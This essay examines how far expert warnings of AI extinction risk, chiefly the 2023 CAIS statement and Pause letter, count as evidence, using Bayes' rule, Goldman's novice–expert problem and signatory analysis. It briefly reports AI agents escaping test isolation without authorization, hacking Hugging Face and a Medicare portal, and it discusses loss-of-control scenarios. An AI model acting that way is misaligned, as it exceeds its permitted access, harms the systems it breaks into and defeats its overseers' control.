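# Expert warnings of AI extinction risk as evidence

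## The 2023 statements and the question they raise

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things people use their intelligence for, such as writing, programming and planning. Since 2023, many of the people who work on it have warned in public that future systems could cause human extinction. One argument is that developers cannot set or fully inspect the goals a system picks up in training, so a system more capable than people could pursue the wrong goal and resist correction. Another is that a person could use a capable system to do deliberate harm, for instance to design a weapon. Judging either argument takes technical knowledge, and both concern systems more powerful than any that existed when the warnings became common.

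Most people lack the expertise to judge these warnings. A legislator or newspaper reader who has never trained an AI system can still see that famous researchers are worried, and may reasonably wonder whether that alone should change their mind. For such readers, much of the case rests on which researchers are worried and how many.

Two documents from the spring of 2023 brought the warnings to wide notice. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT the previous November and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Within weeks, AI risk was on front pages and being discussed in parliamentary hearings.

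### The CAIS statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence followed by a list of signatories. The statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..."

More than 350 people had signed by the day of release, according to Roose's New York Times report, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). Roose described them as executives, researchers and engineers working in AI, which is a little loose because the list also included a former president of Estonia and the pop singer Grimes. But more than 100 of the signatories were professors of AI. The Center for AI Safety checked the names by email or through personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*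 (2023).

The best-known signatories were scientists and the heads of companies building the most capable AI systems. The scientists included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI; Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI; and Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. The company heads were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader from Meta signed. Yann LeCun, who led its AI research at the time and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign either.

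David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, came up with the idea of a single-sentence statement. Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, told Roose that its brevity would let experts sign together even if they disagreed about which dangers were serious or what to do about them. CAIS did not want to attach what he called "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". The organizers first showed the text to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton. It then reached the large AI companies, where some employees signed it.

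CAIS wrote on the statement's page that it wanted to open up discussion of severe risks that people found hard to raise, and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. An opinion is common knowledge in this sense when people share it, know that the others share it, and know that the others know. Hendrycks thought this was missing. He said that even people in the field believed there were only a handful of "doomers", while many researchers privately had the same worry. He called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders.

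Neither purpose requires the signatories to be right. A graduate student who is worried about AI can learn from the list that Hinton is worried too, whether or not AI is in fact dangerous. The list does not prove the danger, and CAIS did not claim on its own page that it did.

CAIS was less careful elsewhere. Its press release described the signatories as a historic coalition "establishing the risk of extinction" from future AI as one of the world's most important problems, and *AI Safety Newsletter #9* repeated the phrase a week later. In a later newsletter, CAIS wrote that it had meant the letter to establish a consensus about risks. Signatures can show that a good many experts are concerned, but not whether the danger is real. Whether "consensus" is the right word depends on how many experts did not sign and why.

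The statement did well at opening discussion. Its signatories came from more than two dozen countries, including China and Russia. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared it and wrote that his government was looking at the matter very carefully. The White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI only a few months before, but by early June, as CAIS pointed out, the Biden administration had a research plan that called for work on existential risk from AI.

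### The Pause letter

On 22 March 2023, ten weeks before the CAIS statement, another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, published a more demanding letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety rules under independent audit. The letter's longer-term requests included new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research. The dangers it listed ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization", but it did not use the word "extinction".

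Bengio and Russell signed, along with Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The count was 27,565 on 5 May 2023 and later reached 31,810 on the Future of Life Institute's website. Those totals are much larger than the CAIS list but are weaker evidence of expert opinion, because anyone could sign. The institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that someone leaked the text before its planned release and that people added false signatures. The institute's staff had written the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. Other signatories first saw it when asked to sign, and the institute accepted that not all of them agreed with every part of it.

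No pause followed. Aguirre (2024), reviewing the letter for the institute a year later in *The Pause Letter*, wrote that the companies had if anything sped up. Governments had been more active. President Biden had signed an executive order directing developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament had passed the EU's AI Act. Aguirre did not show that the letter caused any of this, and work on the European law had begun well before it. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. He had mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down, which is close to what CAIS wanted from its own statement.

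The two documents differ as evidence of what experts believe. A signature on the Pause letter expressed both a belief that AI is dangerous and support for a particular remedy, so a missing signature is hard to interpret. Bill Gates declined to sign it because he doubted that asking one group to pause would solve the problem. Two months later he signed the CAIS statement, so the absence of his signature in April did not mean he was unworried about AI.

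### Existence, probability and priority

The CAIS statement avoids that difficulty by proposing no remedy, but it is so short that readers fill in what it leaves out and tend to conflate three separate claims.

The claim of existence is that AI could kill everyone in some way that nobody can yet rule out. The claim of probability is that the chance of this happening over some stated period is a particular number, say 1% or 20%. The claim of priority is that governments and others should put serious effort into reducing the danger. Accepting one of these claims does not commit a person to the others. An astronomer may be certain that a large enough asteroid would end human life, think the chance of one arriving this century is tiny, and still want public money for telescopes.

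Signatories of the CAIS statement explicitly assert only that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority. The wording presupposes that the risk exists, since it would be odd to ask for the mitigation of a risk one thought was nil, but the statement gives no argument for the risk and no probability, mechanism or date. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out on the day the statement was published that it left out what the risks were, how severe they were, how to reduce them and who should do it.

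It might seem that a high priority implies a high probability. It doesn't, because the stakes enter the calculation as well. A common way to compare dangers is to multiply the probability of each by the size of the loss:

expected loss = probability × loss

The list of signatories cannot serve as a poll on how likely extinction is. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction gives an expected loss of eight million lives, not counting future generations, and a one-in-ten chance gives 800 million. Someone might well think either figure is large enough for a "global priority", so two people whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred can sign the same sentence in good faith. A person who thinks the probability is high might also refuse to sign, perhaps because they see no useful way to reduce it or because they distrust the other signatories.

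People have similarly read too much into the word "alongside". AI can belong on the same list of priorities as nuclear war without being as large a danger. Yet CAIS put "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War" in the headline of its press release, and Roose wrote of a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars. These readings are natural, but they go further than the sentence that people signed.

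The statement gives no mechanism, so readers can't tell which routes to disaster its signatories had in mind. Around the time of the statement, Bengio described four ways an AI system might come to act against human interests, which DW summarized. A malicious person might instruct it to, its developers might specify its goal badly, it might adopt harmful intermediate steps toward a harmless goal, or competition among AI systems might favor the more selfish ones, much as natural selection does among animals. Some signatories may fear routes that others dismiss, in which case they don't corroborate one another as witnesses to the same accident would. Their worries may still add up, since several open routes to disaster are worse than one.

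These subtractions leave a modest but useful conclusion. Anyone confident that the danger was negligible could not honestly have signed, so the list is evidence that several hundred people, many of them leading researchers, thought the chance of extinction from AI was large enough to deserve the world's attention.

### A danger with no precedent

The obvious objection is that the statement groups AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons. Historians can count the people those have killed, but an AI catastrophe is a forecast, and the signatories ask the public to treat it as the same sort of problem.

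Goudarzi (2023) made a version of this point in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on the day the statement came out, contrasting the obvious effects of AI, such as misinformation and bias, with "more hypothetical, science fictionish possibilities". Hendrycks had offered a partial answer in the press release, where he noted that pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19 either. But although the public may have forgotten about pandemics, epidemiologists had the influenza of 1918 to study, and AI researchers have nothing comparable. His comparison with nuclear weapons fits better. He wanted the kind of conversation that nuclear scientists had before anyone had built an atomic bomb, when that danger was also only a forecast. The physicists turned out to be right about the bomb, but one successful warning, picked out afterwards, is weak evidence of how often such warnings succeed.

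AI systems had done harm by December 2026. People had used them to make pornographic fakes, and in June 2023 hackers broadcast a fabricated video of Vladimir Putin declaring full mobilization. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had also broken into outside computer systems. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files (Coker 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The company took months to disclose the breach, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie 2026), and the government ordered an urgent review (Sandle 2026, *Australia’s Medicare AI incident exposes growing challenge of controlling autonomous agents*). This breach is closer to what many signatories fear than a forged video is, but none of these harms came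 near the toll of a pandemic or an atomic bomb.

That leaves outsiders with arguments that are hard to check, some troubling incidents on a much smaller scale, and the opinions of people who know the technology well. How much can those opinions count as evidence when human extinction has never happened and would leave nobody to judge the forecasts?

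## How an expert's opinion counts as evidence for something that has not happened

An expert's warning can be evidence about the risk of human extinction even though extinction has not happened. If the danger itself, or facts that bear on it, helped cause the warning, then hearing it should shift a listener's view. Similarly, an engineer who inspects a bridge and says it will fall is giving evidence about the bridge while it is still standing. The strength of her evidence depends on what led her to say it.

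### The arithmetic of a warning

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, gives the size of the shift. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the probability of the claim.

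The signatories of the CAIS statement asserted that AI risk deserves the priority the statement gives it. Suppose a reader thinks this claim is 10% likely, then learns that several hundred people have signed, including some of the most eminent in the field. If the probability of that much support is 0.8 when the claim is true and 0.4 when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 2. The reader's odds then double from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the probability to about 18%.

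Counting cases shows why the rise is so modest. If 100 of 1,000 alleged dangers deserve the priority, experts might unite in warning about 80 of those 100 and 360 of the other 900. Then 80 of the 440 dangers they warn about deserve the priority, which is about 18%, compared with 10% of all 1,000.

The answer depends heavily on the 0.4, the probability that the speakers would issue the warning even if the claim were false. If they would probably have issued it anyway, that number might be 0.75, and the reader's estimate would barely rise from 10%. If false claims rarely attract such support, it might be 0.08, and the reader would end up thinking the claim slightly more likely than not.

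| Probability of the support if the claim is true | Probability of the support if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's probability afterwards, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.07 | about 11% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | about 18% |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 10 | about 53% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them or can observe who would have signed in 2023 if AI were harmless. Few people would dispute the first probability, because if AI did belong beside pandemics and nuclear war, we would expect many people in the field to say so. The disputes over the warnings are about the second, the probability that the same people would have signed if the danger were negligible. Critics who suspect that researchers copy one another, or that AI companies profit from the alarm, are giving reasons to think it is high, while people who point to researchers who gave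 up money to speak are giving reasons to think it is low.

A signatory's sincere warning is no evidence if he would have been just as worried in a world where AI was safe. The rule also does not determine what probability a reader should start with. A likelihood ratio of 10 raises one reader's probability from 1% to about 9% and another's from 50% to about 91%, so two people can agree completely on how strong the evidence from the signatures is and still disagree about AI.

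### Judging the speakers

A layperson who wants to estimate the second probability has to learn something about the people speaking. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could do this when two apparent experts contradict each other and she lacks the knowledge to settle the question herself. AI risk fits this description well, since Hinton signed the CAIS statement and LeCun did not.

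The philosopher John Hardwig had written that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman disagreed, arguing that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have her own reasons to think the expert's are good. He listed five possible sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track record.

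Goldman called a statement "esoteric" if a novice cannot check it from her own knowledge and "exoteric" if she can. Most of the premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, so the argument gives her limited help in deciding whom to believe. But she can watch how two experts debate. If one rebuts every point and the other leaves several rebuttals unanswered, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman put less trust in quick, smooth answers, because well-coached witnesses give those too.

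Goldman treated credentials as a kind of agreement, since established members of a field award degrees to people who have mastered what they consider basic. He used Bayes' rule to argue that agreement is weaker evidence than a head count suggests, because a second expert adds nothing if he was just as likely to follow the first when the first was wrong as when the first was right. On this view, a thousand disciples who all agree with their guru count as one opinion. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepted that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argued that Goldman's general principle is false and that his formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Either way, a reader of the CAIS list needs to know how independently the signatories formed their views, as well as how many signed.

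An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover. Goldman cited a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The researchers in the company-sponsored studies need not have lied, because an interest can bias an honest person's judgment. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to spot. Goldman gave the example of a research community that habitually overstates its evidence to outsiders to get funding.

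Alvin Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of expertise, because a claim that only specialists can assess today may be one that anyone can check later. Suppose an astronomer predicts a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only specialists can assess that prediction now, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether it was right. Someone who keeps getting such forecasts right has shown their expertise to people who have none. A forecast of human extinction can't be confirmed this way, since nobody would be left to check it, so a layperson has to judge the forecasters by their record on nearer-term questions.

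Goldman concluded that the novice's position is often daunting but not hopeless. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more doubtful that checking up on the experts will reliably make a layperson's judgment better justified. That doubt is reasonable if the aim is to decide which expert is right, but a reader can apply Bayes' rule without deciding that. A reader who learns that a warning came from people with a financial stake, or from people who reached it separately, can move the second probability up or down.

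### When the reasons are available

Another approach is to ask the expert for reasons and then ignore who gave them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about reasoning and the dangers of AI, summed up this principle as "argument screens off authority".

It works like this. If a claim is true, there tends to be good evidence for it, and experts who see that evidence tend to come to believe the claim. An outsider who sees only the belief has to infer backwards, from the belief to the existence of good evidence and from there to the truth of the claim. Someone who can see and assess the evidence directly can skip the first inference, and then the expert's belief tells her nothing further. In symbols,

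P(claim | argument and expert's opinion) = P(claim | argument)

where the vertical bar means "given". A radiologist's opinion that a wrist is broken is worth a great deal to the patient. It is worth very little to a second radiologist holding the same X-ray. The principle also rules out a common kind of double counting. If a reader has fully assessed the arguments for AI risk and found them convincing, she should not then raise her confidence again because Hinton finds them convincing too.

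The equation holds only for someone who can assess the argument completely, and even then only approximately. Experts often know of counterevidence that a written argument leaves out. The reasons they publish may be a small part of what convinced them, and judging how far to rely on one step of the argument may take decades of experience that nobody can write down.

Most readers are much further from the ideal than that. They cannot tell a sound argument about training neural networks from an unsound one that uses the same vocabulary, and people are often poor judges of whether they have understood a technical subject. A long argument is therefore little more useful to them than a short opinion, and the author's standing keeps most of its weight as evidence.

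### An argument with its reasons attached

The CAIS statement gave no argument. In September 2026, some of its signatories published one on a narrower question. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) considered whether AI systems that do AI research could cause an intelligence explosion, meaning that progress would speed up so much that years of advances would take months or less. The 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*.

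AI systems that can do research act as extra researchers, and their work produces better AI systems, which amount to a still larger and faster workforce. Chan and colleagues estimated the size of that workforce from the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that AI systems can generate. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they treated as a researcher's working day. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the tokens needed per day could be off by a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that systems as good as human experts will need about as much computing power to run as today's.

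More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find as a field matures. The authors modeled this with an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labor. λ measures how much extra labor helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up if r, the ratio λ/β, is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

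Ho and Whitfill had earlier estimated r at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues averaged their estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress would then be ten times as fast as it is today, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

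A reader who knows some algebra can check all this and see where it might fail. An endnote gives 90% intervals for r of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values at which there is no explosion. With r at 0.73 and β unchanged, each doubling would take about a fifth longer than the last.

Chan and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses. The estimates of r come from years when computing power was also growing fast, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from bigger computers, which would make r too high. The estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which could make r too low. Ho and Whitfill had measured research labor by counting the people who published in each subfield, which is a rough proxy. Chan and colleagues also said that nobody yet knows whether experiments need proportionally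 more computing power as models grow. If they do, the limited data suggest that software advances alone could not produce an explosion.

Critics of the idea have addressed the same questions, and Smith (2026) summarized several of their arguments in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. Ramez Naam argued that returns to AI research diminish and that, according to OpenAI's own data, AI could still automate only short chunks of the work. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. By contrast, Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI systems improved very quickly because they could practice on problems with checkable answers. These arguments concern returns, bottlenecks and data, and none of them relies on Hinton's reputation.

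Readers of the published reasons still had to trust the companies for some of the most striking evidence. For example, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, but outsiders cannot inspect the records behind that figure.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later examined Anthropic's internal evidence and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A reader who can follow all the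 algebra still has to trust METR and Anthropic for some of the evidence used in the debate.

Chan and colleagues also argued much more fully about the pace of AI progress than about extinction, which they mentioned as the extreme end of what might follow if people lost control of AI. They feared losing control partly because people who do less of the research have fewer chances to notice faults and may lose the skill to fix them. They also described an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly working on security tests in isolation, coordinated with one another, got onto the internet without authorization and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They cited earlier publications for the further step from lost control to extinction. A reader convinced by the paper about the pace of progress could reasonably remain unsure about that step.

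Most people will never read the paper's equations. They will learn about it from news stories such as Olson's (2026) *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself*, which opened with "some of the world's foremost AI researchers" and called Hinton's participation noteworthy. Olson also reported the main bottlenecks and that the authors thought an explosion far from certain, but readers of the story have little choice except to judge the paper by the reputations of the people behind it.

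Publishing an argument still helps a layperson who can't follow it a little, because rivals can look for mistakes in it and the layperson can see whether they find any and whether the authors have an answer. This is Goldman's test of watching the debate. Even for that reader, an argument that has survived criticism from hostile specialists is better evidence than a signature on a warning.

### The reply that opinion without data is no evidence

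Some people argue that expert estimates of AI extinction risk are not evidence, however many are collected. No AI system has ever caused an extinction, they say, so there are no data, and an expert's estimate is just a feeling.

Evidence for a claim is anything that is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, so an opinion can be evidence whether or not the speaker shows any data. A patient whose radiologist tells her that her wrist is broken has good evidence that it is, even if she hasn't seen the X-ray.

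The reply also fails to distinguish data about an outcome from data about what would produce it. Goldman used the first moon landing to show what expertise can do. Rocket scientists had to choose from indefinitely many possible sequences of steps with no earlier landing to learn from, but they had mechanics, engine tests and previous flights. Dismissing their opinion for lack of data on moon landings would have been a mistake.

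But the reply is right about experts who have no access to anything that tracks the truth. Their opinion is worthless as evidence, however many of them share it. Suppose a thousand astrologers agree that a war will start next year. They read the same charts by the same rules and would have agreed whether or not a war was coming, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and their agreement doesn't change the odds of war. More astrologers, longer training or greater confidence would not change the ratio.

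The philosopher Mizrahi proposes a related condition, that treating an expert's judgment as evidence is warranted only if experts are significantly more likely than novices to be right. This is a little too strict, since a novice's opinion can be weak evidence too. But it explains why Hinton's signature on the statement matters more than a passer-by's would.

AI researchers know more about what they are predicting than astrologers do, but less than rocket scientists do. They can see how current systems behave, including whether agents stay within the limits their developers set. Those who work at the leading companies also see unreleased models and internal records, and sometimes the public learns about these only through their opinions. This information helps researchers judge whether developers could lose control of a more capable system. It is much less help in judging whether such a system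 would go on to kill everyone, which depends on weapons, biology and how governments respond. A machine-learning researcher may know little more about that than any other thoughtful person, which makes a warning of extinction weaker evidence because the researcher would be more likely to give it even if the risk were low.

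## Who signs, who does not, and how independent they are

More than 350 people had signed the CAIS statement by the day of its release, but CAIS did not publish how many people it had asked or how many refused. The number of signatures alone does not show what share of experts agree, because that also depends on how many experts there are. If 20,000 people do research on AI, 350 of them would be under 2%. The other 98% might include thousands who agreed but never saw the text, or hardly anyone who agreed.

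A dispute about evolution shows how misleading a list of names can be. In 2001 the Discovery Institute, an American organization that opposes the standard theory of evolution, began collecting the names of scientists who doubted it, and eventually gathered more than 1,000. The National Center for Science Education responded with a parody, a list of scientists who accept evolution that was open only to people called Steve or a variant such as Stephanie. That list also passed 1,000 names, although only about 1% of Americans have such a name.

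In a small enough group, a reader can work out what share signed. For example, two of the three people who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks signed the CAIS statement. But three is a tiny sample, and once you know who signed, it is easy to pick a group that makes support look high. Surveys are the usual way to avoid these problems because they start from a defined group of researchers, though many of those researchers never answer.

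### What the CAIS list contains

The Center for AI Safety sorts its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The first 50 names include 29 AI scientists and 21 notable figures. The notable figures include a congressman, the environmental writer Bill McKibben and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe. Their signatures are weak evidence about whether developers can control AI, though these signatories may have sensible views about what governments should worry about.

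The CAIS categories do not separate researchers from people who run companies. CAIS lists Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic as AI scientists, but Altman of OpenAI as a notable figure. This is defensible because Hassabis and Amodei made their names in research and Altman did not. But a reader who kept only the AI scientists to remove commercial interests would still include two of these three company heads, along with three co-founders of OpenAI and two of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. That reader would also exclude Joseph Sifakis, who won a Turing Award for work on proving that computer systems behave as specified.

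Employer is a better way to sort the signatories. Twenty of the first 50 signatories listed a position at a company that develops AI, counting Google and Microsoft, and 12 of those 20 are in the "AI Scientists" category. The other 30 include 17 AI scientists, among them Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Norvig, four researchers at Chinese institutions, and Andrew Barto, who helped found reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by trial and reward. Affiliations show only where people worked at the time, however. Hinton had left Google a few weeks earlier, and Norvig had directed research there.

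CAIS put famous people at the top, so the proportion of company staff among the first 50 signatories doesn't show the proportion in the rest of the list. Across the whole list, more than 100 signatories were professors of AI. A few of them also worked for companies, as David Silver did for Google DeepMind, but most presumably did not. Removing everyone on a company payroll would therefore leave about a hundred academics, including several of the best-known people in the field. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, has accused large AI companies of promoting the fear of extinction for their own benefit. Even if that is true of the executives, it does not explain why so many professors signed.

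### Why people signed the Pause letter

A signature doesn't show why someone signed. In the spring of 2023, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec, asked early signatories of the Pause letter for their reasons (*Why They're Worried*, 2023). They sent 143 emails, to the first 100 signatories with public addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through online forms.

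Most of these people were the experts whose names had made the letter credible. The Future of Life Institute had personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before publishing it.

Struckman and Kupiec report that only "a few" of the respondents shared the letter's focus on existential risk, but give no exact number. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe, and almost nobody had much hope of a six-month pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but saw that the famous names would attract attention. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

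The signatories interviewed shared the belief that companies were releasing powerful systems too fast. Most brought up job losses. Others feared convincing falsehoods, scams, military uses, or the power a few companies were accumulating. The interviewees signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. James Koppel, one of the few who worried most about extinction, argued that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humankind would be reason enough not to build it.

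The study is small, and about three-quarters of the emails went without a contribution. People who feared extinction may have been either more or less willing than others to talk to two students. But even if the results are far off, many experts would still have signed for other reasons, so the number of signatures on the Pause letter doesn't measure how many people expect AI to kill everyone.

The finding applies less to the CAIS statement, whose one sentence is about extinction. Someone who cared only about scams would have had little reason to sign it. A person can also have both kinds of worry. Barto told Struckman and Kupiec that he was concerned about propaganda and about companies trying out untested products on the public. He also described how a system might produce something its designers never wanted by optimizing the objective they gave it. About a month later, his name was on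 the CAIS list.

Still, people often sign things they only roughly agree with. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, told the students, "Obviously you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this." A shorter document leaves less to disagree with, but people may sign it because they like its general message.

### The case against the statements

Yann LeCun, the third winner of the Turing Award for neural networks, replied to the CAIS statement on Twitter that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet. He thought that until someone had a basic design for AI as capable as a dog, it was premature to discuss how to make it safe. In a 2019 article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. They wrote that evolution gave that desire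 to some social animals, including us, and that engineers have no need to build it into a machine.

The second argument is the better one. People who fear AI usually answer that a machine needs no desire for power to be dangerous, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the machine has more resources and isn't switched off. Recent events have weakened the argument about dogs. The AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 and hacked other organizations may not have been superhuman, but it was clearly not too early to discuss how to make them safe. LeCun has blamed such incidents mainly on engineering failures, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). He may be right, but engineers could fail in the same way with a more capable system.

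Other critics objected that the Pause letter drew attention away from harm that was already happening. In a well-known 2021 paper, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had called language models "stochastic parrots" because they string words together by probability, without reference to meaning. The Pause letter cited the paper to support its warning. The four replied that the letter focused too much on imaginary machine minds, and that the real dangers came from companies that exploited workers, took other people's data, spread huge amounts of synthetic text and images, and concentrated power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products did.

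Many of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had the same worries and signed anyway. The four critics thought the letter's framing was harmful, because talk of uncontrollable minds makes the damage seem to be nobody's fault. This is a serious objection to how the letter described the problem, but a weak argument that more capable systems would be safe.

On the day CAIS published its statement, the philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published a reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They accepted that recent advances had perhaps made it more likely that a future system would wipe out humanity, but they were not convinced that preventing this was a global priority. They argued that a malicious or reckless person using AI could do anything a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. They also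 pointed out that the industry leaders who had signed the statement were well placed to use AI to accumulate wealth and power, and that the regulations those leaders proposed would strengthen their position.

Lazar and colleagues argued that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads who signed should shut down their data centers at once and hand everything over to governments. But they thought most signatories believed the danger was further off and depended on some unpredictable scientific advance. In that case, they argued, more urgent harms should come first, and dealing with those would also build institutions that could handle later dangers.

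The dilemma leaves out a common position. Someone may think the danger is ten years away and that preparing for it will take ten years. A company head may also believe that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful rivals, although this belief also serves the company's interests. The incidents of 2026 have since made it harder to treat loss of control as a distant problem. But the point about people misusing AI still stands, and the word "extinction" in the CAIS statement doesn't exclude misuse.

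Lazar and colleagues accepted that the risk exists but disputed that it should be a priority. LeCun's arguments are about how likely extinction is. Counting both as experts who think AI is safe overstates how much experts disagree about the danger itself.

In July 2023 the British Computer Society, a professional body now known as BCS, published an open letter stating that AI was not an existential threat to humanity and would be a force for good if people made the right decisions about it. The letter called for professional and technical standards, and more than 1,300 people signed. The CAIS list had 350 names but included many more of the leading AI researchers. That is a good reason to give it more weight, but it means judging the signatories' expertise instead of counting them as votes.

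### Shared sources

The CAIS signatories did not all form their opinions independently. Ilya Sutskever was Hinton's doctoral student, Ian Goodfellow was Bengio's and Dan Hendrycks was Dawn Song's, and all six are among the first 50 names. Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, who founded DeepMind together, are also among them. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long treated AI risk as one of its main causes, gave CAIS about $5 million in 2022 and had also funded Russell's research center at Berkeley. Many people who worry about extinction have read the same few books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019).

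Some critics trace the warnings to a shared philosophy. Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies existential risk, linked the Pause letter to longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a leading moral priority. In Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Torres argued that longtermists had persuaded billionaires and companies to pursue powerful AI by promoting it as humanity's savior, and were now alarmed by the result.

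This is a milder case of Goldman's guru and his disciples, because a former student may well share any misjudgment Hinton has made about neural networks. That doesn't make the signatories wrong, since students also learn true things from their teachers.

Statisticians can calculate how much this matters in a simpler case. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, each is as accurate as the next, and the errors of any two have correlation r, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If σ² is the variance of one person's error, a measure of how widely it tends to spread, then the variance of the error in their average is

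σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors were unrelated, this would be σ²/n. The average of the correlated estimates is therefore only as accurate as the average of a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 350 people and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is about 5. With a correlation of 0.05 it is about 19.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number for 350 people | Effective number for 700 people |
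|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 700 |
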